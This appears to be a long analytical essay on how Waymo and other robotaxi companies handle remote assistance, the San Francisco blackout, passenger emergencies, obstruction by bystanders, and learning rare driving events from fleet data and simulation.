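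Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed at around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at junctions. Some stopped in the middle, and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

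Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on 9 January Waymo refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later it disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That is an average of nearly two stops per car, and the more than 1,500 confused robotaxis described in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) were stops rather than cars. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, but in about 60 cases someone had to come and move it.

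City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for police and fire crews. The city called that line 31 times in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The county's transport agency, SFCTA, reports that stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. A deputy fire chief said remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car even when a crew gets through. Since July 2026, AB 1777 has required companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds.

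### How a queue forms

Such a system can cope for hours and then fail when requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. For example, 70 agents who spend 30 seconds on each request can answer 140 a minute, but 800 cars that each ask for help every two minutes would make 400 requests a minute.

The queue doesn't grow for ever, because a car that is waiting doesn't ask again. Let $N$ be the number of cars, $\mu$ the number of answers the agents can give per minute, and $Z$ the minutes that a car drives between one answer and its next question. Once the agents are overloaded, each request takes about

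$$W=\frac{N}{\mu}-Z$$

minutes. Here that comes to 3.7 minutes, and about 520 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment. If the cars asked only every six minutes, the agents could just keep up and most waits would be short. The example is generous to Waymo in one way, since it gives San Francisco all 70 agents while the rest of the fleet goes without.

Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that the cars managed the early stages of the blackout. As it went on, he said, they met more dark junctions and sent more checks, which increasingly overloaded the system, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Jain also said that the agents' location had made no difference. He's probably right, because delays in a queue depend on how many agents there are and how long each one takes. Waymo wouldn't tell the hearing how many agents it had added.

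Stalled cars make the problem worse by blocking each other. In pictures from that day, Smith noticed robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis. Somebody may have to free these cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each car sends its own request and the next free agent, perhaps on another continent, handles that request separately.

Koopman called the episode an operational management failure rather than a failure of the cars' software. Waymo did have about five hours' warning, and its planners could have done the arithmetic long before that. But the software also contributed, because it made cars wait for an answer that most of them probably didn't need.

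In the example, clearing the queue would take 160 agents. Reducing the number of questions is cheaper, and Waymo has concentrated on that. Its staff can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often about dark signals, and a sudden rise in such requests sets off an internal alert. These changes address power cuts, but an earthquake would raise other questions, about rubble and cracked roads, in hundreds of cars at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Smaller mass stalls have continued. KQED reported that on 4 July 2026 more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours.

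### Missing intelligence or rare backstop?

Markey's office leans toward the view that remote staff supply the general intelligence the car lacks, and argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. The companies prefer the view that the car can do the whole job and rarely needs human backup.

The known questions don't fit the first reading very well. Telling whether a bus has its lights on or a traffic signal is dark is a matter of perception, and the right response is in the driver's handbook. A cleanliness check has nothing to do with driving. Finding a way past a half-unloaded van comes closer to requiring general intelligence, since the agent may have to guess what the people around it will do next. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, as its cars have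 got better at changing lanes and avoiding things. That suggests engineers can automate much of what agents once did, though Motional didn't give the total number of interactions.

The companies' reading also has a weakness, because remote help can be indispensable even if cars rarely need it. Waymo told Markey that its cars settle most questions before an answer arrives. At the dark signals, the cars waited for an answer, and when none came, the streets filled with stationary cars. An average over a normal week is a poor measure of how much the fleet depends on people on an evening like that one.

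Waymo also argues that the raw number of requests is not important for understanding how well its system performs. This argument has some merit, because a cautious car may ask about things it has already got right. Outsiders therefore also need to know what share of answers change what the car does. Suppose Waymo's cars ask an agent about the road once every ten miles. If one answer in 100 changes the plan, people alter the driving about 4,000 times in a week of four million miles, which would support the companies. If half the answers do, people alter it 200,000 times, or once for every two rides, which would support Markey.

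California's regulator, CPUC, now requires detailed reports on cars that stop when they should be moving, which it did not collect before. Waymo claims confidentiality for the figures in its quarterly filings and has made an exception only for the power cut. The figures would show how often cars get stuck for two minutes or more, but not how often an agent answers a question in ten seconds, which is far more common.

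To settle the matter, the companies would have to publish how often cars ask for help and wait for an answer, broken down by type of question, as well as the longest waits at busy times and the agents' error rate. The most informative figure would be how often the car would have made a mistake without help. A company could measure this by recording what the car was about to do before each answer arrived and having reviewers judge afterwards whether the car or the agent was right.

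## Passengers, bystanders and people who interfere

A taxi driver also looks after passengers, for example by waking one who has dozed off or leaving quickly if someone threatens the car. In Gazetteer SF's late 2024 article *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*, Koopman calls human drivers "the captain of the ship" and asks who the captain is when a computer can only navigate traffic. Robotaxi companies have divided these duties among software, an app, support staff and the emergency services. The table mostly describes Waymo, whose arrangements are the best documented.

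| What a taxi driver does | What happens in a robotaxi |
|---|---|
| Wakes a sleeping passenger, or notices that one is ill | Support staff talk through the car's speakers, check the cabin cameras and call 911 if nobody answers |
| Agrees a better place to stop | The passenger changes the destination in the app or presses "pull over" |
| Helps someone in, and shuts the door | Nobody helps; if a door stays open, the company pays a gig worker nearby to shut it |
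| Deals with passengers who misbehave | The company charges a cleaning fee or calls the police |
| Talks to an angry bystander | Staff may use an outside speaker, or the bystander can ring a support line |
| Drives away from a threat | Usually nothing; the car may stand still until the police arrive |

Of a human driver's jobs, changing where the car stops has been the easiest to replace. Riders can add stops or ask the car to pull over at any point in the trip, according to a Waymo statement in CleanTechnica's *Is Safety A Much Bigger Issue For Robotaxis Than We Assume?* (2024). Helping someone into the car is the hardest to replace, because a passenger with a walking frame needs physical help.

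### Sleepers, births and emergencies

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride home in Los Angeles in 2025. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers and then called 911, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. He woke when firefighters opened the door, nearly an hour after the trip ended.

Emergency crews in Austin use the term "sleepers" for robotaxi riders who fall asleep and don't respond, and counted 99 cases in Waymo's first nine months there. Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 in 2025. The problem predates Waymo's expansion. Digital Trends reported that Cruise's staff called 911 for three unresponsive riders within a couple of months, and that the crews found people dozing.

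If the assistant can't tell whether a passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital, so probably about three of the 99 calls did. A taxi driver could have woken most of the other passengers by shaking them. Bryant Walker Smith argues that by doing this work, local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving. The caution has some value, since a taxi driver may wrongly assume that a silent passenger is drunk. But a cabin sensor that detected breathing would probably spare the crews many of these journeys without needing to understand people.

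On 8 December 2025 a woman gave birth in a Waymo on her way to a San Francisco hospital. Transport Topics' *Woman Has Baby in Waymo Self-Driving Taxi in San Francisco* reports that the company's support team noticed "unusual activity", called her and alerted 911, but the car got to the hospital before emergency services reached her. Waymo would not explain how it knew something was wrong, according to Fortune (2025), so it's unclear whether software or a person noticed first. This was at least the second birth in a Waymo, after one in Phoenix.

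The arrangement worked well here partly because the car was already going to the right place. If a passenger has a stroke on the way home, somebody has to notice and then either send the car to a hospital or send an ambulance to the car. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, argues that its cars can be safer in an emergency than a taxi whose driver may not know how to respond. Trained staff probably do give a dispatcher better information than a frightened driver would, but they can't roll an unconscious passenger onto his side.

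Tom Dwiggins, fire chief in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, wants all robotaxi companies to agree on one way to immobilise a car, open its doors and contact its remote staff. A crew that arrives within four minutes has no time to look up which company's car it is dealing with.

### Passengers who misbehave

In July 2026 Waymo disabled a car in San Mateo, California, and alerted the police to its passengers, two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from the car (Neuman, 2026, *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*). In September the company called the police on two passengers who were handling a rifle (Landymore, 2026, *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle*).

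A taxi driver might have done the same, or might have been too scared to. The Next Web (2026) describes riders as trading the adult in the front seat for cameras and a company that will call the police. Staff watching through a camera are safe from the passengers, so they can intervene more easily. But they may find it harder than a driver would to tell a toy gun from a real one, and a mistaken report could send armed officers to a car full of teenagers.

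All of this demands little of the driving system, which only has to stop when told. Routine messes demand even less of it. Waymo charges passengers $50 for cleaning if they report their own spills, and $100 if the next passenger finds them.

### Nobody to shout at

Bystanders have fewer ways to get a response. A woman waited behind two motionless Waymos at a junction for 50 minutes before calling the police, according to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*. She could have walked up and spoken to a human driver after the first green light.

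Residents can ring two support numbers to have a Waymo moved, according to Gigafact's *Is there a phone number residents can call* (2026). One leads through a phone menu to general support, and the other goes to Google. That is tolerable for someone whose driveway is blocked, but few people stuck at a green light will know either number. Support staff can also talk to people in the street through a speaker on the outside of the car. This might calm someone who wants an explanation, but someone who hates robots might argue instead.

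### Held in place

Anyone who knows that a robotaxi stops for people can keep it from moving. An object can also disable one, such as a traffic cone on the bonnet, which a human driver would get out and remove. In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel, which opposed the expansion of Waymo and Cruise, posted a video showing that a cone disabled the companies' cars in this way, according to *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023).

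Blocking a robotaxi is more serious when a passenger is inside. In 2024, one man and then another stood in front of a Waymo carrying a woman named Amina V. She described feeling helpless in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. When she called support, the operator had already seen the situation through the cameras. Late that year, a man tried the door handle of a Waymo at a red light in San Francisco, waved a knife at the passenger and walked away. Gazetteer SF, which described a video of the incident, found no report up to then of anyone violently assaulting or robbing a robotaxi passenger.

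In January 2026 a man pounded on the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two others, and screamed that he wanted to kill them for "giving money to a robot". The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* reports that Fulop called 911 and Waymo. The company told him that he couldn't drive the car himself and that nobody could instruct it to move while a person stood nearby. After six minutes the attacker wandered towards a crowd that seemed to support him, and the car drove away.

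On 9 May 2026 two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson in San Francisco's Marina District. One grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed still while they smashed its windows and climbed on it. Remote support declined Watson's request to move the car, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, which summarises a newspaper report. The attack lasted about ten minutes. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Watson, who was in the front passenger seat as the windscreen shattered, could not sound the horn. He reported a possible cut from the glass and sought therapy. Waymo refused to give him its footage.

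In these cases, people understood the situation but could not make the car move. A human being had seen what was happening to Amina V., and Watson could describe his attackers to support as they broke the glass. Both the passengers and the support staff had general intelligence, but they could not use it to move the car. Waymo warns riders in its published policy that a car may remain stationary until the police arrive.

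### Why people do it to robotaxis

A human driver deters obstruction partly by being unpredictable. Suppose that someone gains $g$ from blocking a car, whether as a joke, a protest or a robbery. Let $r$ be the chance that the driver keeps going, $D$ the harm this would do to the person in the road, $c$ the chance of a legal penalty and $F$ its size. If he weighs these up, he will block the car when

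$$g>rD+cF$$

Suppose a pedestrian values the joke of stepping in front of a car at $20 and would pay $100,000 to avoid a broken leg. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a human driver will hit him and break his leg, the expected cost is $100, so he stays on the pavement. If the car always stops, that chance, $r$, is zero, and only the law can deter him.

A robotaxi's cameras can record people who vandalize it. In August 2025 a man faced four charges over repeated damage to Waymos, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). A year earlier the same office had brought 17 counts against another man, who pleaded not guilty. The office said the cars' own cameras had filmed all 17 incidents, which took place over three days.

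But filming someone doesn't help if nobody can identify him or wants to prosecute. In Denver, a man has been stopping in front of Waymos, boxing them in with cones from his car boot and throwing eggs at them. Waymo counts at least 30 attacks, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). In late November the man was still unidentified, and prosecutors had declined to file criminal charges because they considered it a civil matter.

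The formula also assumes that people calculate, so it poorly describes the man who attacked Fulop's car, or a crowd. In February 2024 a crowd destroyed a Waymo in San Francisco (Fortune, 2024). During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people vandalised several more, at an estimated $150,000 to $200,000 per car, and there were earlier cases of people throwing fireworks into robotaxis (Fortune, 2025). In a riot, an operator's best defence is probably to keep its cars out of the area.

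### What else the car could do

Waiting with the doors locked is the right response to most obstruction. One reader of The Autopian defended it in a comment, arguing that a stationary car endangers nobody and that the authorities should deal with the attacker. However, the passenger remains at risk, and six or ten minutes is a long time to have only a window for protection. Stopping for people also carries some risk in ordinary traffic. Westword reported a collision in Denver in August 2026 after a Waymo stopped for a pedestrian waiting at an unmarked crossing.

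Reversing works against one person if the road behind is clear, but it fails against a crowd, a queue of traffic or a ring of cones. Pranksters could also herd a car down the street if it backed away from everyone who approached it.

It's hard to see why Watson had no horn button. Sounding the horn takes little effort and might bring witnesses, though it could enrage the attacker. If the button always worked, some passengers would honk late at night and wake the neighbours, but support staff could keep it switched off until a rider reports a threat.

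Companies now rely on calling for help. Besides calling the police, Waymo can send roadside staff to drive a stuck car, and says they arrive within a few minutes. These staff are better suited to dealing with a breakdown than an armed attacker. Koopman also doubts that ordinary call-centre staff could rescue a passenger by driving the car remotely, because they would take too long to understand the situation. He suggests giving a small team of crisis specialists full control of the car, but someone would then have to accept responsibility for their actions.

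The car could also drive on with a person in the way. Suppose that edging forward with someone at the bumper causes a serious injury once in 200 attempts. If everyone's injuries count equally, the car should move only when the passenger's risk of serious injury from staying put is higher than that. A man asking for a phone number poses a far lower risk, but two men breaking the windscreen may well pose a higher one. A rule against ever moving near people is therefore right in nearly all cases but wrong in the worst ones. Replacing it with judgement would create new errors, because a passenger late for a flight could claim to be in danger to get through a demonstration.

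The Autopian concludes that every remedy makes the car behave dangerously, and that society, not the companies, should decide how much danger to allow. This is persuasive when the remedy is to drive at people. It is too pessimistic about sounding the horn or reversing down an empty street, neither of which needs a public debate first.

### A human driver's choices

Human drivers have few good options either, as a commenter on Level 5 cars pointed out in the debate over general intelligence. Having a person at the wheel doesn't prevent attacks. Bastone's *'Pull into a secure location'* reports that police in Arizona heard of at least 21 incidents over two years in which people attacked Waymo's cars or threatened the test drivers inside. But those drivers, unlike today's passengers, could drive away. Waymo told them to head for a secure place, such as a shopping centre car park, and then decide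 whether to call 911.

Driving away through a crowd can lead to injuries. On 25 July 2020 a man drove a Jeep through a demonstration on an interstate in Aurora, Colorado, and someone opened fire, injuring two protesters. The Colorado Sun (2020) reported that prosecutors would not charge the driver without further evidence, because he appeared to be avoiding people and trying to leave. The law could excuse one frightened man for a decision made in seconds, but a company that programmed 4,000 cars to do the same could expect much less sympathy, because it would have decided calmly and in advance.

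A robotaxi also has some advantages over a taxi. Another commenter on *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* noted that a driverless car does not respond to a gun. A robber can still frighten the passenger, but he can't force a driver to take him anywhere. When police in Los Angeles found a man in the driver's seat of a Waymo, the company said that unauthorised people could not drive its cars, according to Police1. A passenger alone at night also has no driver to fear. After another car followed her home, one rider told the Anchorage Daily News (2024) that she would still feel safe in a Waymo by day but might prefer company after dark. There are too few known cases to establish which kind of taxi is safer overall, and which cases become known depends too much on who posts a video.

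### Brooks's list, about nine years on

Brooks described many of these problems in an early essay, *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, which seems to date from 2017. He drew most of them from his neighbourhood of narrow one-way streets in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and suspected that cars would need to be as intelligent as a human to handle them all.

| Brooks's case | Position in late 2026 | Result |
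|---|---|---|
| A passenger changes her mind, or wants to correct the driving | The app accepts new destinations and stops, but not driving advice | Partly solved |
| A vehicle blocks a narrow street, and the car must decide whether to honk | Cars get round obstacles better; there is little evidence about their use of the horn | Partly solved |
| A closed road leaves no legal way out, and empty cars pile up | Waymo has left the freeways, but cars still pile up in cities | Remains |
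| An officer directs the car by hand | Waymo recalled 4,488 cars over this in November | Remains |
| Police want to pull the car over | Waymo's cars are designed to stop for sirens and lights, and support staff talk to the officer | Largely solved |
| A tow truck must move a car that might start up | Company staff can fetch stuck cars, but emergency crews still lack a standard shutdown procedure | Partly avoided |
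| A crash leaves nobody to exchange details with | Support staff review the crash and send someone to document it | Solved by staff |
| An empty car needs fuel | Electric cars return to a staffed depot | Avoided |

Most of the progress came from reorganising the work around the car. Brooks wondered how an empty car would find out who had hit it, and in practice the company sends a person. Waymo's *What to do after a collision* warns that a car may drive on after a crash to find a safe place to stop, which is what Cruise's car was trying to do when it dragged a pedestrian. A commenter named Brad had predicted much of this under the original essay. He expected companies to avoid difficult roads and call a control centre about the rest, and added that humans fail at strange situations all the time, "and we deploy them". Brooks replied that they hardly disagreed, except that he expected even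 partial adoption to take at least a decade, and both forecasts have held up rather well.

The remaining cases are mostly those in which the car has to interpret people on the spot, such as when deciding whether to use the horn. Brooks would give a soft toot to a driver waiting for a passenger, a loud one to a plumber's van, and none to someone helping a frail resident out of a car at a care home. All three vehicles are stopped in the lane, but the right response depends on who is in them and what would embarrass or distress those people.

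His scenario of empty cars piling up has also come true on a larger scale. Barmann reports that after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, the mayor wrote to the state that driverless cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" and brought traffic to a standstill. The mayor asked for rules requiring companies to prove they can keep people moving before they deploy at such events. Waymo replied that it had served the Super Bowl and World Cup matches successfully.

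Brooks also asked whether a car should obey a passenger who tells it to ignore a taunting teenager in the road. Amina V., Fulop and Watson were all in some version of that situation, and none of them could get the car to move.

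## Learning rare situations from driving and simulation

When a robotaxi mistakenly enters a funeral procession, the company can change the software in every car it runs, whereas a human driver's mistake teaches only that driver. How well updating the fleet works for rare events depends on whether anyone notices the mistake, whether the fix covers more than one scene, and how often such scenes occur.

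### From a bad moment to a new release

Waymo describes its learning process as a cycle that starts with the Critic, a model that reviews driving logs and grades them for safety, obedience to traffic law and comfort. Suppose a robotaxi drives into a gap in a funeral procession and the driver behind has to brake. The Critic may flag the moment because of the braking, or a resident may complain. Labelling software sorts the recording by type, then engineers or models produce a better response, in which the car waits until the procession has passed. This response becomes training data. The retrained software drives through the same scene in simulation, where the Critic checks that the fault is gone, and Waymo releases the software to the fleet if it passes a safety review.

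Waymo calls this the outer loop. In the inner loop, the software trains entirely in simulation through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards and penalties for its actions.

The company needs an automatic critic because there is too much driving for people to review. At four million miles a week, rules like those Xu and colleagues used to find rare scenes would leave people 4,000 miles to look through, of which about 1,200 would be worth keeping.

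A critic can flag only driving that it can recognise as bad. Waymo writes that without a critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework", but the company adapts both the critic and the driving software from the same foundation model. If neither connects a hearse with the people standing still on the pavement, and nobody has to brake, the drive will look smooth and lawful in the log. A mourner's complaint might then be the only sign that anything went wrong.

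The safety review also relies on judgement. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one testing specialist at each of nine companies in six countries. The companies decide when to release software using a mixture of requirements, collision results, mileage targets and engineering experience. None of the nine specialists knew a generally effective way to define "safe enough", or to tell when a set of test scenes was complete. The sample is small, and the researchers found seven of the nine through their own contacts. A review can also miss faults, as presumably happened with the Waymo release of August 2025 that made cars drive past school buses.

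### Traffic that reacts

The simplest way to test a fix is to replay the recording with the new software controlling the car. But once the fix makes the car behave differently, the recording is no longer a good guide to how other drivers would react. Suppose a robotaxi waited too long to merge, and a van behind it in the next lane kept going. In the replay, the new software starts to merge. On a real street the van's driver might slow down and let the car in, but the replayed van follows its recorded path and the test records a collision. Software trained on enough collisions like this would learn never to merge.

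In Waymo's closed-loop simulation, the other road users react, so each needs a model to choose its next move. The model can be a simple rule, such as keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, or a network trained to imitate recorded drivers. It can also be a copy of the driving software.

Driving software trained in simulation can learn the habits of the simulated cars around it and then do worse among cars that drive differently. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained driving software by self-play, in which one network controls all the cars and learns by trial and error. They tested it on 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's public recordings. The software caused almost no collisions among cars run by the same network. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among cars that followed a simple distance-keeping rule, and 100 billion steps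 of training did not close the gap.

One remedy is to vary the simulated drivers during training, so that some are pushy and others timid. Distelzweig and colleagues credit an earlier project, GigaFlow, with getting robust driving this way after 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. But in their own benchmark, pedestrians and cyclists, whose reactions matter most in a social situation, only replay their recorded movements and don't react. Waymo's simulator is probably more elaborate, so the gap may not be the same size there.

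### Events that nobody recorded

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates scenes instead of replaying recorded ones. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a large and varied set of videos and produces interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to output lidar data as well as camera images. Because the underlying videos cover far more than driving, the simulator can produce events that Waymo's fleet has never encountered.

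Engineers can control the simulator in three ways. They can write a text prompt to set the weather or time of day, or to describe a whole scene. They can specify a layout to place road users and set the traffic lights. They can also use driving inputs to replay a real trip with a different decision, for example to find out whether a car that yielded could safely have gone first. The simulator can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a scene as Waymo's sensors would record it.

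Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Practice on scenes like the last one should help a robotaxi handle a performer on stilts. But almost all the examples involve strange objects, bad weather or physical hazards, and a few show reckless or wrong-way drivers. None involves a shared custom such as a funeral procession. A prompt could presumably produce a hearse and a line of cars, but it's less clear that the simulated mourners would behave like real ones when a robotaxi pulls into the line.

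Waymo's announcement has no figures for how closely the generated scenes match real ones, or for how much they improve the driving. One of its examples is a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. About two months later, a Waymo in San Antonio slowed down for real flood water and drove in. The incident shows that being able to generate a kind of event isn't enough, because somebody also has to generate the version that the software gets wrong, and the Critic has to identify the right response. It doesn't prove that the simulator is useless for floods, since still water in a cul-de-sac hardly tests what to do on a 40 mph road.

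### How long the fleet must wait

A fleet driving four million miles a week encounters an event that occurs once in 10 million miles about every two and a half weeks, and one that occurs once in a billion miles about every five years. Testing a fix on the road takes far longer than encountering the event once, because the cars would have to handle 29 encounters in a row correctly to show with 95% confidence that the fix works at least nine times in ten ($0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05).

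| The event occurs once in | Average wait for one | Time to collect 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | Under 2 days | 7 weeks |
| 10 million miles | 2.5 weeks | 17 months |
| 100 million miles | 6 months | 14 years |
| 1 billion miles | Nearly 5 years | 139 years |

For the rarest events, then, a company has to rely on simulation to test its fixes, however good or bad the simulation is.

How much the fixes improve safety depends on how many kinds of event there are. Let $p_i$ be the rate per mile of kind $i$, and suppose, generously, that the company fixes each kind for good the first time it meets it. After $n$ miles, the expected rate of surprises it has not yet fixed is

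$$R(n)=\sum_i p_i\,e^{-p_i n}$$

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) gave two examples that both start with one dangerous surprise per million miles and assume a billion miles of testing. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The cars meet each kind about ten times, and the fixes remove practically all the danger. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The cars meet only 1% of them, so even after those are fixed, a surprise still occurs every 1.01 million miles.

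Some situations on real streets are common and others are rare. Ordinary driving reveals the frequent faults first, so early fixes help most and later ones help less and less. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing thousands of such faults might hardly change how often the system fails. Engineers who invent bizarre scenes in a simulator may spend their time on faults this rare, perhaps including any that an encounter with a lion would reveal. A rare fault can still deserve the effort if it would kill someone.

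### Estimating the chance of something new

Koopman's two fleets start with the same rate of surprises, but a company could tell them apart by checking whether its surprises repeat. The standard tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose engineers have sorted $n$ odd events into kinds, and $f_1$ of the kinds have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next odd event is of an unseen kind is about

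$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a fleet logs 200 odd events in a month. Escaped dogs, street parties and 26 other kinds of event turn up more than once, and 12 kinds turn up only once, including a man carrying a door across the road. The estimated chance that the next odd event will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. The estimate uses the one-off events because they are the only ones in the log that would have been new to someone who had seen just the other 199.

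In Koopman's example with 100 kinds of surprise, the billion miles produce about 1,000 surprises and almost no one-offs, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are one-offs, so the estimate is 99%.

The number of one-off events depends on how finely engineers sort them. Engineers will find few if they group all lane closures together, but many if they separate closures by the spacing of the cones, the curve of the road and the hour. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Splitting 14 activities by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement produced 78 states, and a larger share of the wearer's time then fell into states with too few examples. For a robotaxi, a category is useful if a fix for one event in it also works for the others. Much of the dispute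 over rare events is about how broad such categories can be.

Checking the estimate every week and releasing the software as soon as it looks low is also risky, because the estimate will sometimes look low by luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper limit that stays valid however often a developer checks. They tested it on logs from AI coding agents, not on cars. Their method assumes that events keep coming from the same distribution, or from one that differs in a known way. If the distribution is fixed, the chance of meeting an unseen kind of failure can only go down as testing continues.

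### What simulated people can't teach

The chance of meeting an unfamiliar situation on a street can also rise, because people invent new things to do. People could not disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets until the cars existed, so no earlier recording could have prepared the software for it. The same is true of the man trapping Waymos in Denver.

Customs also differ from city to city. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman lists several, including chairs that hold a parking space, families who walk to worship on Friday evenings, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light turns green. A simulator whose simulated drivers learned from recordings of Phoenix would contain no Pittsburgh lefts unless someone added them. *WorldOcc* (2026), a paper on a new driving simulator, describes a similar limitation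 in an existing benchmark, whose simulated traffic reacts to the car but only imitates recorded behaviour.

People also change how they treat robotaxis as they get used to them. Suppose 2% of waiting pedestrians step out in front of an approaching robotaxi in its first year in a city, when they aren't sure it will stop, and 10% do two years later. A simulator built from the first year's recordings would underestimate the later rate fivefold. Tests in the simulator wouldn't reveal the error, because the car would handle the simulated pedestrians well.

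Waymo partly agrees, writing that no amount of simulation or driving with a human aboard can replicate the situations and reactions that its cars meet when they are fully in charge. The claim suits Waymo, which has more driverless miles than its US rivals, but the incidents in which people put traffic cones on robotaxis' bonnets support it. The claim also implies that companies will learn how to handle some situations only after their cars have mishandled them in public.

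### Does experience shrink the tail?

Waymo says its cycle lets a driverless system "systematically address the long tail". Its report *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) offers some support, because its models drove better in closed-loop simulation as their size and training grew. But better driving on average does not necessarily mean better handling of the rarest events. Zhao and colleagues also warn that forecasts based on a past decline in failures are occasionally badly wrong, especially for software that is already very reliable.

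The driver-assistance company Mobileye also thinks that the tail can be beaten, but not by scale alone. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, point out that a model's error typically falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the amount of training data and $\alpha$ is about 0.1 or less. At 0.1, cutting the error from one in 100 to one in a million takes $10^{40}$ times as much data. They blame this partly on the tail itself. If the $i$-th most common kind of scene has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, they calculate that

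$$\alpha=\frac{\beta-1}{2\beta}$$

which is 0.1 when $\beta$ is 1.25. The heavier the tail, the closer $\beta$ is to 1 and the slower the learning.

Their answer is an AI agent called Meteor, which looks for whole classes of failure. In one case it suggested that a model needed to detect a head, a torso and legs before it would recognise a person. The agent then searches millions of hours of recordings for scenes such as "feet hidden by car hood" and checks whether the model fails on those too. If it does, the scenes go into training, with generated ones added where real ones are scarce. Formally, the training aims for

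$$\min_\theta\,\max_s\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\bigl[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is a class that the agent can name, $G(s)$ produces variations of it, and $\ell$ is the error of the model $f_\theta$ on input $x$ with correct answer $y$. The model improves on whichever class has the worst average error, however rare that class is on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the tail is huge but "enumerable". They report no measurements of how much Meteor improves driving. The method also needs a correct answer for each scene, which is hard to supply when it depends on how mourners expect a car to behave.

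Koopman doubts that any company can collect enough cases. Many are new combinations of ordinary things, such as a person, a pole and a stop sign. A person with a hand on a fixed stop sign is probably a pedestrian, and the car should stop, let her cross and then go. If the pole is loose and the person is holding it up, he is a road worker, and the car must stay until he turns the sign round. Koopman himself once slowed down because a dog in the road looked odd, though he had no rule for this. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash he couldn't see, and its owner was at the roadside.

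An online post, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, makes the objection more general by arguing that rare problems differ in kind, so fixing one doesn't fix the others. Someone replied that the big technology companies build very complex software by fixing problems as they come up. The response was that their software is full of bugs and doesn't need to be highly reliable, whereas a car's software does.

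The two views predict different patterns of repeat failures. If experience shrinks the tail of rare situations, fixing a failure should sharply reduce the failure rate per encounter with similar events, even when the details change. Most new failures should be of kinds the fleet has never encountered, and each year a smaller share of its odd events should be of kinds seen only once. If each fix works only for the specific case that prompted it, the same mistake should recur when the cones are in another layout or the bus is at another angle, and old faults should reappear in each new city.

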